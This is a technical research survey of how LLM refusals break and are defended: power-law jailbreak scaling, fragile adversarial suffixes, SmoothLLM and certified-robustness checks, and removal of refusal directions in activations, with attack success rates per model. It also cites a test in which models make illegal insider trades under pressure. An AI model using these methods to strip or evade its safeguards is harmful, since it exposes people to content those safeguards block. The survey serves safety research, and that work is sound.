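For any single request, the chance that refusal survives falls exponentially with the number of tries. For a whole collection of requests, the average can fall much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by the spread of $p$ across requests. Let $f(p)$ be the density of requests with escape chance $p$, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $C\,p^{b-1}$ for some constants $C$ and $b$. For large $N$, the share of requests still unbroken is then

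$$\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp\;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty p^{b-1}e^{-pN}\,dp\;=\;C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in tries divides the unbroken share by the same factor, $10^b$. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this pattern near zero.

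The table compares two made-up collections of requests, each with an average escape chance of 1%. In one, every request has that same chance. In the other, the chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 49.5, which puts many of them close to zero and makes $b$ equal to 0.5.

| Tries per request | Unbroken, equal chances | Unbroken, spread-out chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
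| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 22% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 7% |

The two collections look almost the same after ten tries, but after 1,000, almost no requests in one remain unbroken, while more than a fifth in the other do.

The share of harmful requests that succeed at least once generally grows with the number of random variations tried. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed earlier data on 159 harmful requests to several models and found the expected exponential pattern for individual requests. The averages across requests followed power laws for versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The average for Llama 3 8B rose faster because every request succeeded within the available number of tries, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the rise.

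The curve therefore tells us more about basins than a single success rate does. A power law means that some requests are far harder to break than others. If some had no escape under the chosen variations, the unbroken share would eventually level off above zero. But a flat stretch could also be a decline too slow to detect without more tries. With 1,000 tries per request, an escape chance of zero looks much the same as one of 1 in 100,000 per try.

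### Thin pockets of failure

A prompt chosen to get past refusal can also be fragile, in that most small random changes to it bring the refusal back.

The early evidence came from attacks that append to a harmful request a string of characters optimised by a program to make the model comply. The defence in *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. Its guarantee assumes that a string always fails once at least $k$ of its characters change.

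Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion weights and found that success declines gradually. For optimised strings on Llama 2 with $k$ randomly replaced characters, they fitted the success rate

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

The fitted rate starts at about 30%, falls to 4.4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. Replacing a block of adjacent characters instead makes the rate fall more slowly and level off at 4.3%.

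The size of the drop suggests that the optimised strings sit in narrow pockets, with refusal in most directions. If compliance lay on one side of a flat boundary, a random change to a compliant prompt would restore refusal at most half the time, but here changing six characters removed about 85% of the successes. Random characters could also push any prompt systematically towards refusal, which may explain part of the drop.

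Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the strict assumption with the assumption that a string still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. In their example, the string makes up 100 of the prompt's 240 characters. The defence alters 24 characters in each copy, $k$ is 6 and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. At least six of the altered characters fall in the string about 98% of the time, so the attack fails on an altered copy at least about 93% of the time. The attack would almost never win a vote among ten such copies.

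This calculation requires the 5% limit to hold for each string separately, but the fitted curve is an average over many strings. The average would also be 5% if 5% of the strings survived every alteration and the rest survived none. The attack would then succeed with those 5% of strings however many copies the defence used. The average doesn't show these most important cases, and the same problem arises when $p$ varies across requests.

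Other failures are much broader. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion weights. Without any defence, four models refused all the prompts, Phi-4 complied with 24% and Granite 4.1 with 56%, for an average compliance rate of 13.3%. The average was 15.2% with a defence that altered 10% of the characters and took a vote among ten copies, and 16.0% with one that took a vote among seven paraphrases. The prompts that worked seem to lie in regions where models still comply after spelling changes or rewording.

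The small differences between defences are probably noise. Pratap and colleagues tested a filter meant to block prompts with unusual wording. It never flagged a prompt, so it can't have prevented any jailbreaks, yet the jailbreak success rate on Phi-4 was 11% in that test instead of 24%. Repeating the test may therefore be enough to change the result by more than ten points. The rise from 24% to 38% under the character-level defence, which Pratap and colleagues attribute to the defence itself, may also be noise.

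Fluent prompts can also fall into narrow pockets. In a test scenario published in 2024, a model acting as a trader comes under pressure to use inside information. Researchers later wrote 200 variants with the same meaning but different lengths and ran each 100 times per model. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in more than 85% of runs with the published text, but in about 1% with shorter variants. Claude Haiku 3 failed most often with the published text and variants of similar length, and Claude Sonnet 4 never failed.

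The researchers suspect that the published text entered the models' training data and made them more likely to fail on it. The evidence for this is limited, because failures also increased for other variants of similar length, and a much shorter version may leave out some of the pressure that makes the trade tempting. A new scenario of the same length, absent from the training data, would help separate these explanations. Either way, a benchmark that used only the published text would misrepresent how Llama 3.3 handles similar prompts.

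### Guarantees for every change within a radius

Random tests can miss rare changes that flip a decision, and a search for such changes can fail because the search method is weak. Certified robustness avoids both problems by proving that a decision stays the same for every change of a given type up to a given size, called the certified radius.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example called erase-and-check. The procedure uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the versions left after erasing one token from the end, two tokens, and so on up to $d$. If the filter labels any version harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt. Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request and someone appends up to $d$ tokens to disguise it. One of the erasures restores the original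 request exactly, so the procedure still blocks the prompt.

The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests is therefore also the certified accuracy. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task, though the 100% was measured on only 120 prompts. The procedure labelled at least 97% of safe prompts correctly when it erased tokens from the end.

The time a check takes depends on where the added tokens may go. With the small classifier, checking a prompt took 0.30 seconds when the added tokens could be a block of up to 30 adjacent tokens anywhere in the prompt. It took 28 seconds when up to six tokens could be scattered through the prompt, because the number of combinations to erase grows very quickly.

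With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the guarantee covers about $10^{94}$ possible endings of 20 tokens. But it covers only additions, so it no longer holds if one word of the request itself changes. It also applies to the filter, not to the model's own refusal. Pratap and colleagues found that erasing 10%, 30% or 50% of each fluent jailbreak left the average success rate at 13.2%, almost the same as without a defence, because the jailbreaks contained no plainly worded request for the erasures to uncover.

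Randomised smoothing covers changes to the request as well. The software makes many copies of a text, keeps a random selection of words in each, and takes the majority decision. Suppose a text has $n$ words, each copy keeps $s$ of them, and someone changes $d$ words. A copy is unaffected if it keeps none of the changed words. The chance that it keeps at least one is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

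The changes can therefore move the probability of refusal by at most $\Delta$. If refusal has a share $p$ of the votes, it keeps its majority whenever $p-\Delta>\tfrac12$.

For a 20-word text, if each copy keeps ten words, changing a single word gives $\Delta=0.5$, so even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. A unanimous vote certifies against one changed word if each copy keeps eight words, two if it keeps four, and five if it keeps two. A larger radius therefore requires the model to recognise a harmful request from only a few of its words.

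*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports average certified radii of about 15 tokens for Llama 3 8B's refusals while keeping 70% of the tokens. With that much text kept, the formula allows no changes. The paper gets larger radii because its algorithm uses a weaker condition than its proof. If $\rho=1-\Delta$ is the chance that a copy avoids every changed token, the proof requires a winning margin above $2(1-\rho)$, but the algorithm accepts any margin above $1-2\rho$. The reported radii are therefore not valid guarantees. With 10% of the tokens kept, the proof's condition would allow about six changes, but the paper reports that accuracy on a general-knowledge test then drops to 34%, from 68% with 70% kept.

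More credible results from 2025 are smaller and concern ordinary tasks. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hidden words with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning has drifted. With GPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for judging sentiment, 3.51 for classifying news and 1.16 for solving maths problems. These radii apply to a shortened version of each text with only its most important words. They also depend on an extra factor between 0 and 1 that reduces $\Delta$, on the assumption that the model's answer often stays the same when a copy includes a changed word. Someone who picks the worst possible words could violate this assumption.

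Counting only substituted words leaves out insertions and deletions. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers all three by deleting random tokens from each copy, since texts of different lengths can shrink to the same shorter text. It deletes more from longer texts, which can usually lose more words without changing the classification. On four language tasks, this increased the median number of texts within the certified region by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to about five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of reachable texts by roughly a million.

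Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 copies per text, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands. For models that write free text, the 2025 paper adds a classifier that sorts responses into categories, so its guarantee also depends on how that classifier defines harm.

Better methods can reduce this drawback, but a large certified radius in edits may be undesirable for refusal, because it would guarantee that the model refuses harmless questions that differ from a harmful one by only a few words. A more useful certificate would cover only changes that preserve the harmful meaning, but it would require a reliable definition of "the same meaning", which none of these methods has.

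### Measuring the width of a basin

A random test estimates how many nearby prompts escape refusal. If a model refuses all 300 randomly chosen single-word edits, the true share of escapes is below about 1% at the 95% confidence level. For the prompt with 1,000 neighbours, up to about ten could still escape refusal, and even one escape would put the boundary one edit away. The test supports a claim that the model refuses most neighbours, but it doesn't establish a minimum distance to the boundary.

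If a search finds a prompt six edits from a refused one that makes the same harmful request, and the model usually answers it when sampled many times, then the nearest such prompt is at most six edits away. A failed search is weaker evidence, because a better method or a longer search might succeed.

A valid certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest escape. If it covers all changes of up to two words, the nearest escape must be at least three words away, and it could be much farther. If a search also finds an escape at six words, the nearest one is between three and six words from the original request. Both measurements must use the same system and count edits in the same way. A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote over many altered copies of the request, so a search on the ordinary model would measure a different basin.

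## The directions inside a model that control refusal

The calculation of random and deliberate steps assumed a flat boundary between refusal and compliance in a space with thousands of coordinates. Since 2024, researchers have found something similar in the activations of real models. Pushing the activations in one direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, and erasing that direction can make it answer harmful ones. Researchers still dispute whether each model has one direction like this or several. Either way, what these findings mean for the boundary between prompts is a separate question.

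### Subtracting one average from another

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a method called difference in means. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations after the instruction, just before the response. Let $\mu$ be the average activation for the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the average for the harmless ones. The difference is

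$$r=\mu-\nu,$$

and $\hat r=r/\lVert r\rVert$ is the same direction with length 1.

Each layer and token position gives a different $r$. Arditi and colleagues kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal on 32 other harmful prompts. Adding it also had to cause refusal, and removing it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

They then tested the chosen direction in two ways. To add it, they replaced each activation $x$ at one layer with $x+r$. To remove it, they replaced $x$ at every layer with

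$$x'=x-\hat r(\hat r^{\mathsf T}x).$$

$\hat r^{\mathsf T}x$ is the component of $x$ along the direction $\hat r$. Removing the direction sets this component to zero and leaves the part of $x$ perpendicular to $\hat r$ unchanged.

An example with two coordinates shows the arithmetic. Suppose three harmful and three harmless prompts have these activations:

| Prompts | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
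| Harmful | (4, 7), (6, 6), (5, 5) | (5, 6) |
| Harmless | (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 3) | (2, 2) |

Then $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. The components of the harmful prompts are 8.0, 8.4 and 7.0, and those of the harmless prompts are 2.2, 2.6 and 3.6. Suppose the model refuses whenever the component is above 5. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation (3, 1) gives (6, 5), with a component of 7.6, so the model now refuses. Removing the direction from the harmful activation (6, 6) gives

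$$(6,6)-8.4\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.96,-0.72),$$

with a component of 0, so the model complies.

### Thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, which covered ten categories, including harassment and malware. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and a safety classifier labelled many of the responses unsafe. In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction made the models refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

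The effect was much stronger in some models than in others. Arditi and colleagues measured the log-odds that a response would begin with a typical refusal word. Removing the direction lowered the average to −4.2 or less in every model, or a probability of at most 1.4%. Adding it to harmless prompts gave an average of 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, or more than 99.9%, but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, or about 53%. These numbers probably overstate the effect somewhat, because they were measured on the same prompts used to choose the direction.

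Removing the refusal direction did little damage to other abilities. Scores on most general tests fell by less than one point on average, but every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

### Why a causal test says more than a correlation

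Harmful and harmless prompts can also differ in other ways, such as topic, length and style. Any of these can affect the difference between the averages, and a direction that only tracks topic could predict refusal perfectly without influencing it.

For example, suppose a different model uses only the first coordinate of the six activations above and refuses when that coordinate is above 3.5. It refuses the same three prompts. The second coordinate is at least 5 for the harmful prompts and at most 3 for the harmless ones, so it also separates them perfectly. But the model doesn't use the second coordinate, and only an intervention can show this. Setting that coordinate to zero doesn't change which prompts the model refuses.

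Adding a direction shows whether it is enough to cause refusal, and removing it shows whether refusal depends on it, at least for the prompts tested. Neither test shows what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues point out that it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and later work suggests that models encode harmfulness separately.

Interventions can also give misleading results, because a large enough disturbance breaks the model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) transferred a refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba, which has a different architecture from most language models, into a Mistral model. Removing that direction gave an attack success rate of 92.5%, but only 3.0% of those responses were coherent. A direction taken from a model with the more common architecture did control refusal in Falcon-Mamba.

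The size of the added vector also matters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies refusals when a model lacks the knowledge to answer. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a refusal direction turned up to 87% of wrong answers into refusals, but the added vectors were 6 to 25 times as large as a typical activation. The paper therefore repeats the experiment with vectors smaller than the activation itself, and with random directions as a control. Adding the refusal direction still caused refusals, but subtracting it left between 26 and 30 of 30 refusals in place.

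Random directions are a useful control for removal as well. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed up to ten random directions from the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and the refusal rates didn't change. But in the 1.7-billion-parameter version, removing random directions raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45%. In a very small model, then, part of the effect of removing a refusal direction may come from general damage to the model.

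### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started with a random vector and adjusted it step by step so that removing it would make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless prompts.

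They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. Take $N$ vectors $b_1,\ldots,b_N$ of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The cone they span is the set of all combinations

$$\lambda_1b_1+\cdots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

except zero. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight could push the model towards compliance. In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of the plane. During the search, Wollschläger and colleagues repeatedly drew random vectors from the cone and adjusted the $b_i$ so that these vectors, as well as the $b_i$ themselves, met the three goals.

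To test each cone, they drew 256 vectors from it and measured the attack success rate after removing each one. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But the weakest vectors worked less well as the cones gained dimensions, especially in the smaller Qwen models, and in Gemma 2 2B performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

A cone of effective directions doesn't prove that a model has several controls. In the two-coordinate example, the model's only control is the component along (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 to either coordinate of a harmless prompt pushes that component above 5. Setting the second coordinate to zero makes the model comply with all three harmful prompts, and setting the first to zero makes it comply with two. The two axes are at right angles, but each passes both tests almost perfectly only because it overlaps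 with the single control.

Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. Since being at right angles doesn't make two directions independent, they proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if removing $\mu$ doesn't change the cosine between the activation and $\lambda$ at any layer, and vice versa. This also rules out indirect effects, where removing one direction in an early layer changes what later layers compute about the other.

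They found several directions that approximately met this condition with the difference-in-means direction and with each other. Removing any one of them worked much better than removing a random vector, although directions found later in the search worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing them together worked better than removing them one at a time, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

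Refusal directions that are independent of the difference-in-means component are harder to explain with a single control. If every direction worked by changing that component, none could be independent of it. But a later computation could still combine the independent signals into one decision, and tests of representational independence don't check for that.

### When one direction is too few

Other researchers have removed several directions at once. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) used a self-organising map, a grid of points that training spreads over a cloud of data. They trained a grid of 16 points on the activations for 4,000 harmful prompts. They then subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from each point, which gave 16 candidate directions. With only one point, the method reduces to difference in means.

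An automated search then chose the best sets of two to seven directions. The table shows attack success rates on 159 harmful requests. The optimised single direction comes from the method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

| Model | None removed | One: difference in means | One: optimised | Two | Best of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 15% | 32% | 82% | 88% |
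| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 39% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen 7B | 43% | 81% | 83% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 46% | 75% | 46% | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% | 88% | 89% | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18% | 78% | 76% | 89% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B with extra safety training | 0% | 5% | 1% | 16% | 26% |

In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference in means achieves only 39%, but removing a better single direction achieves 92%, so the low result came mostly from the averaging method. Llama 3 8B is a stronger case for several directions, since removing even the optimised single direction achieves only 32%, while removing a pair achieves 82%. Some of this gap may come from the search, which tried at least 128 combinations and kept the most successful. Searching for the best single direction among the same 16 candidates would show how much.

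The directions that Piras and colleagues found are moderately to strongly aligned with each other and with the difference in means. They argue that refusal occupies a curved region covered by many similar directions, and that requiring the directions to be at right angles to each other may discard useful ones. Removing seven directions from Llama 2 7B erased most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. It also erased many of the differences among harmful prompts, reducing the spread of their activations from 5.85 to 1.25.

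Winninger compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, then extracts the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest.

| Model | None removed | One: difference in means | One: classifier | Three: classifier | Five: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
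| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction is enough to break most refusals in the smallest model and about half in the next, but not in the 8B and 14B models. Winninger concludes that refusal in large reasoning models is multi-dimensional, which is a reasonable reading of the 8B results. Five directions also failed on the 14B model, so either refusal there involves many more dimensions or the method missed the relevant ones. Winninger chose the layers by how well their activations separated harmful from harmless prompts, which is a correlation, while Arditi and colleagues chose by the effect on refusal.

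Size alone can't be the reason, because a single direction worked in the 70- and 72-billion-weight models that Arditi and colleagues tested. The reasoning step might be the reason if it gives the model a second chance to notice that a request is harmful. Newer training might also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs. After direction removal, the refusal remaining in the newer releases ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than in the older ones.

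The extra directions in Qwen3 8B have only limited control over refusal. Adding the strongest direction caused refusal. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon made the model write nonsense, and adding the third, fourth or fifth had little or no effect. The extra directions may carry information that helps the model keep refusing once the main direction is removed, without being able to start a refusal themselves.

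### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some concerned crime, hate speech or unqualified professional advice. Others were responses to questions that were incomplete, had no definite answer, treated the model as a person, or asked for something it couldn't do. One kind was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

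They calculated a difference-in-means direction for each kind. In Gemma, the cosine between the directions for two kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Directions calculated from different prompts of the same kind had cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

A cosine of 0.5 still means a lot of overlap, because random directions in thousands of dimensions have cosines close to 0. We would get this value if each direction were the sum of a common part and an equally long part of its own, with all the parts at right angles. But some of this overlap could come from the method, because the harmless prompts for ten of the 11 kinds came from the same pool, and anything peculiar to that pool would appear in all ten directions. We therefore can't tell from the cosines alone how much the kinds share.

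Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models responded to 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones.

At that strength the model refuses almost everything, so any set of working directions would look alike. Results for weaker pushes are more informative. At 30% of the full strength, Gemma refused 38% of harmless prompts with some directions and 82% with another, so the directions differ in power. But when two directions cause the same rate of refusal on harmless prompts, they seem to cause similar rates on harmful ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed twice the strength of the crime direction to make Gemma refuse 66% of harmless prompts. At those strengths, Gemma refused 100%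 and 98% of harmful prompts with the two directions.

The directions also affected how the model refused. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's classified refusals cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for incomplete questions, 76% cited a lack of clarity, although the requests were clear and harmful. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where most directions produced refusals on safety grounds.

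Removal gave different results. The table shows the share of previously refused requests, across all 11 kinds, that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 11 | 1% to 74% | 14% to 39% | 0% to 14% |
| One calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87% | 70% | 81% |

The mixed direction is also a single direction, yet it worked on most requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a substantial common component. The mixture used a different set of harmless prompts, which might explain part of its advantage. The paper also reports that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse. This doesn't fit the test above, in which one such direction stopped only 2% of Gemma's refusals, although about 65% of the requests were safety-related.

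### One control with several inputs

Splitting refusal into a common part and private parts can explain why adding and removing give such different results. Suppose that each kind of refusal has an activation pattern $c+p_i$, where $c$ is common to all kinds and $p_i$ belongs to kind $i$, and that all of these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Suppose also that whether the model refuses depends only on the amount of $c$.

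Adding the direction for any kind also adds $c$, so all 11 directions induce refusal. Per unit of length, each direction adds $1/\sqrt2$, or about 71%, as much $c$ as adding $c$ directly, so a vector about 1.4 times as long adds the same amount of $c$.

Removal can't be made stronger in this way, because it stops once the component reaches zero. If we remove the direction of kind 1 from a request of kind 2, the amount of $c$ that remains is

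$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}=\frac12.$$

Half of the signal remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels the parts specific to each one, and removing this average eliminates all of $c$ for all 11 kinds. This matches the pattern Joad and colleagues found.

They also looked for the common part with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, few of them active at once. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) that were most specific to refused requests. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, were on every list. This overlap may exaggerate the size of the common part because the lists may be too long. If far fewer than 1,000 features were active at that position, the rest of each list would be features tied with one another, and the same tied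 features could fill every list. The steering results are stronger evidence, since adding just ten refusal features raised refusal much more than adding random features did.

So both sides of the dispute can be right about the models they studied. Several signals, each with its own direction, could feed into one shared control, and researchers would find one direction or many depending on where and how they looked. But this account needs a later shared step to explain the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, and nobody has identified that step. Some refusals also seem to bypass the control altogether.

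Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared refusals that come from safety training with refusals of harmless questions when the model was told to refuse everything. They tested Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted an intervention as successful only if the response stayed coherent. One direction was enough to induce or suppress safety refusals, and more directions added little. Even five directions were not enough for the instructed refusals, and removing the safety direction had little effect on them.

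The instructed refusals may not be as complex as this suggests. Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from activations at the end of the prompt, but took the directions for instructed refusals from the end of a finished response, after the model had already refused. A fairer comparison would use the same position for both. The finding that the safety direction doesn't transfer is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how they found the other directions.

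Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from three Llama 2 models and tested them on 159 requests. Without a system prompt, the models gave harmful answers to 61% to 80% of the requests. With the standard Llama 2 system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the rates were only 4% to 23%. The written instructions apparently restored much of the refusal without the removed direction. The same system prompt had little effect on Qwen models.

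A direction that controls whether a response opens with a refusal may also not control the rest of the response. *Centered Ablation* (2026) removed a direction at the last layer of Gemma 2 9B, which stopped the model from opening with a refusal. But in 116 of 240 cases the model then deflected the request, and the attack success rate stayed near 14%. A second direction distinguished these deflections from compliance, but removing it alone had no effect, and switching between the two directions worked no better than using only the first.

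### From activations back to prompts

Suppose that a model does have a single linear control. The boundary between refusal and compliance is then flat in activation space, but this doesn't determine its shape in prompt space. Let $h(x)$ be the activation that the model computes for a prompt $x$. The quantity that controls refusal is

$$c(x)=\hat r^{\mathsf T}h(x).$$

The component $c(x)$ is a linear function of the activation, but the activation depends on the prompt through many layers of nonlinear computation, so $c(x)$ can change in almost any way as the wording changes.

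Suppose the log-odds of refusal are $2(c-5)$. The model will then almost certainly refuse a harmful prompt with $c=8.4$. The instability band, defined here as refusal probabilities between 10% and 90%, runs from about $c=3.9$ to $c=6.1$. If each small edit changes $c$ by at most 0.1, reaching the band takes at least 23 edits, and crossing it takes at least about 22 more. If replacing one word lowers $c$ by 5, that single edit skips the whole band. Refusal depends on $c$ in the same way in both cases, but the first prompt is deep in a basin, while the second is next to a thin boundary.

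The same control can also produce a smooth or a rugged landscape. If prompts lie along a line at positions $t$ and $c=5+3\sin t$, the model switches between refusal and compliance about every 3.1 units. If $c=5+3\sin(100t)$ instead, it switches about every 0.03 units. Ruggedness in prompt space therefore doesn't show that a model has a complicated refusal mechanism.

Editing a model's activations may produce states that no real prompt would, so Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether prompts can affect one of their independent directions. They optimised strings of text to suppress that direction and make the model comply, and the strings succeeded on 36% of harmful requests. This shows that text can affect the direction, although the strings may also have worked in other ways.

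The format of a prompt can also affect refusal, even when the topic stays the same. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a single-letter answer to questions about hazardous knowledge suppresses refusal.

Two kinds of refusal can depend on the same direction and still differ in how easily they break down. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same prompts to compare refusals in conversation with refusals to act through software tools. It gradually removed more and more of a refusal direction common to both. In every model where both kinds of refusal broke down, the tool refusals broke down first. Testing only conversation would therefore overestimate how much interference refusal can withstand when the model acts as an agent.

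Refusals of very different requests can fail together if they share a control. Suppose a certain change to a model has a 1% chance of disabling any given refusal mechanism. The chance that 100 refusals would all fail at once is 1% if they rely on the same mechanism, but practically zero if each relies on a separate, independent one. So when refusals share a mechanism, seeing a model refuse 100 different requests is much weaker evidence that it will keep refusing after such a change than 100 independent pieces of evidence would be.

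Prompts can exploit this dependence too. Arditi and colleagues took one optimised string that bypassed refusal in Qwen 1.8B and appended it to 128 different harmful requests. On average, the refusal component fell to about its level on harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length left it high. The experiment covered only one string and one very small model, but the string didn't have to be adapted to each request, as we would expect if refusing them depends on the same mechanism.

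## How rewording moves a request inside the model

The string that Arditi and colleagues appended to 128 requests lowered the refusal component without changing the requests themselves. Ordinary rewording can lower it too. Measuring activations alongside responses can help explain why the model answers a reworded request. The model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still represent it as harmful and answer anyway.

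### Signals at five levels of rewording

Wu and colleagues measured the activations and responses of three models at each of the five levels of rewording. The table shows the ASR on AdvBench requests and the highest projection onto the refusal direction at any layer. They report no projections for Qwen3 8B.

| Version of the request | Llama 2 7B: ASR | Llama 2 7B: projection | Llama 3.2 3B: ASR | Llama 3.2 3B: projection | Qwen3 8B: ASR |
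|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 0.677 | 2% | 0.273 | 2% |
| Substituted words | 0% | 0.677 | 4% | 0.273 | 4% |
| Reordered syntax | 1% | 0.551 | 26% | 0.254 | 11% |
| Heavy reformulation | 19% | 0.427 | 26% | 0.215 | 56% |
| Longer context | 42% | 0.083 | 90% | 0.035 | 77% |

In Llama 2, reordering the syntax lowered the projection by almost a fifth while the attack success rate stayed at 1%, so the projection showed a drift towards the edge of the refusal basin before the responses did. In Llama 3.2, the same level of rewording raised the attack success rate to 26% but barely changed the projection, so a small drop in the projection isn't always harmless.

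The models' next-token probabilities also became more spread out, with average entropy rising from 0.345 to 0.435 in Llama 2 and from 0.235 to 0.334 in Qwen3.

When the projection falls, the model refuses less, as we would expect if the refusal signal controls refusal. Wu and colleagues describe the fall as a "decoupling" of internal safety signals from behaviour, but it seems to be a decoupling of the refusal signal from the harmfulness of the request.

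To test whether the signal has a causal effect, researchers suppressed the refusal direction in the last four layers of Llama 2. For the original requests, the projection fell from 0.565 to 0.193, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 1% to 4%. Heavily reformulated requests had a much higher projection, 0.437, yet their ASR was 19%. For the requests in a longer context, the suppression left the ASR at 42%.

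The last four layers may be too late to change the decision. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer of Llama 2 models, most harmful requests got harmful answers. So the refusal direction may still matter, even though the small effect means that the projection in the late layers can't explain the rise in ASR by itself.

### Does a gradual rise prove an instability band?

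Wu and colleagues infer an instability band from the gradual rise in ASR, but sharp boundaries could produce the same rise.

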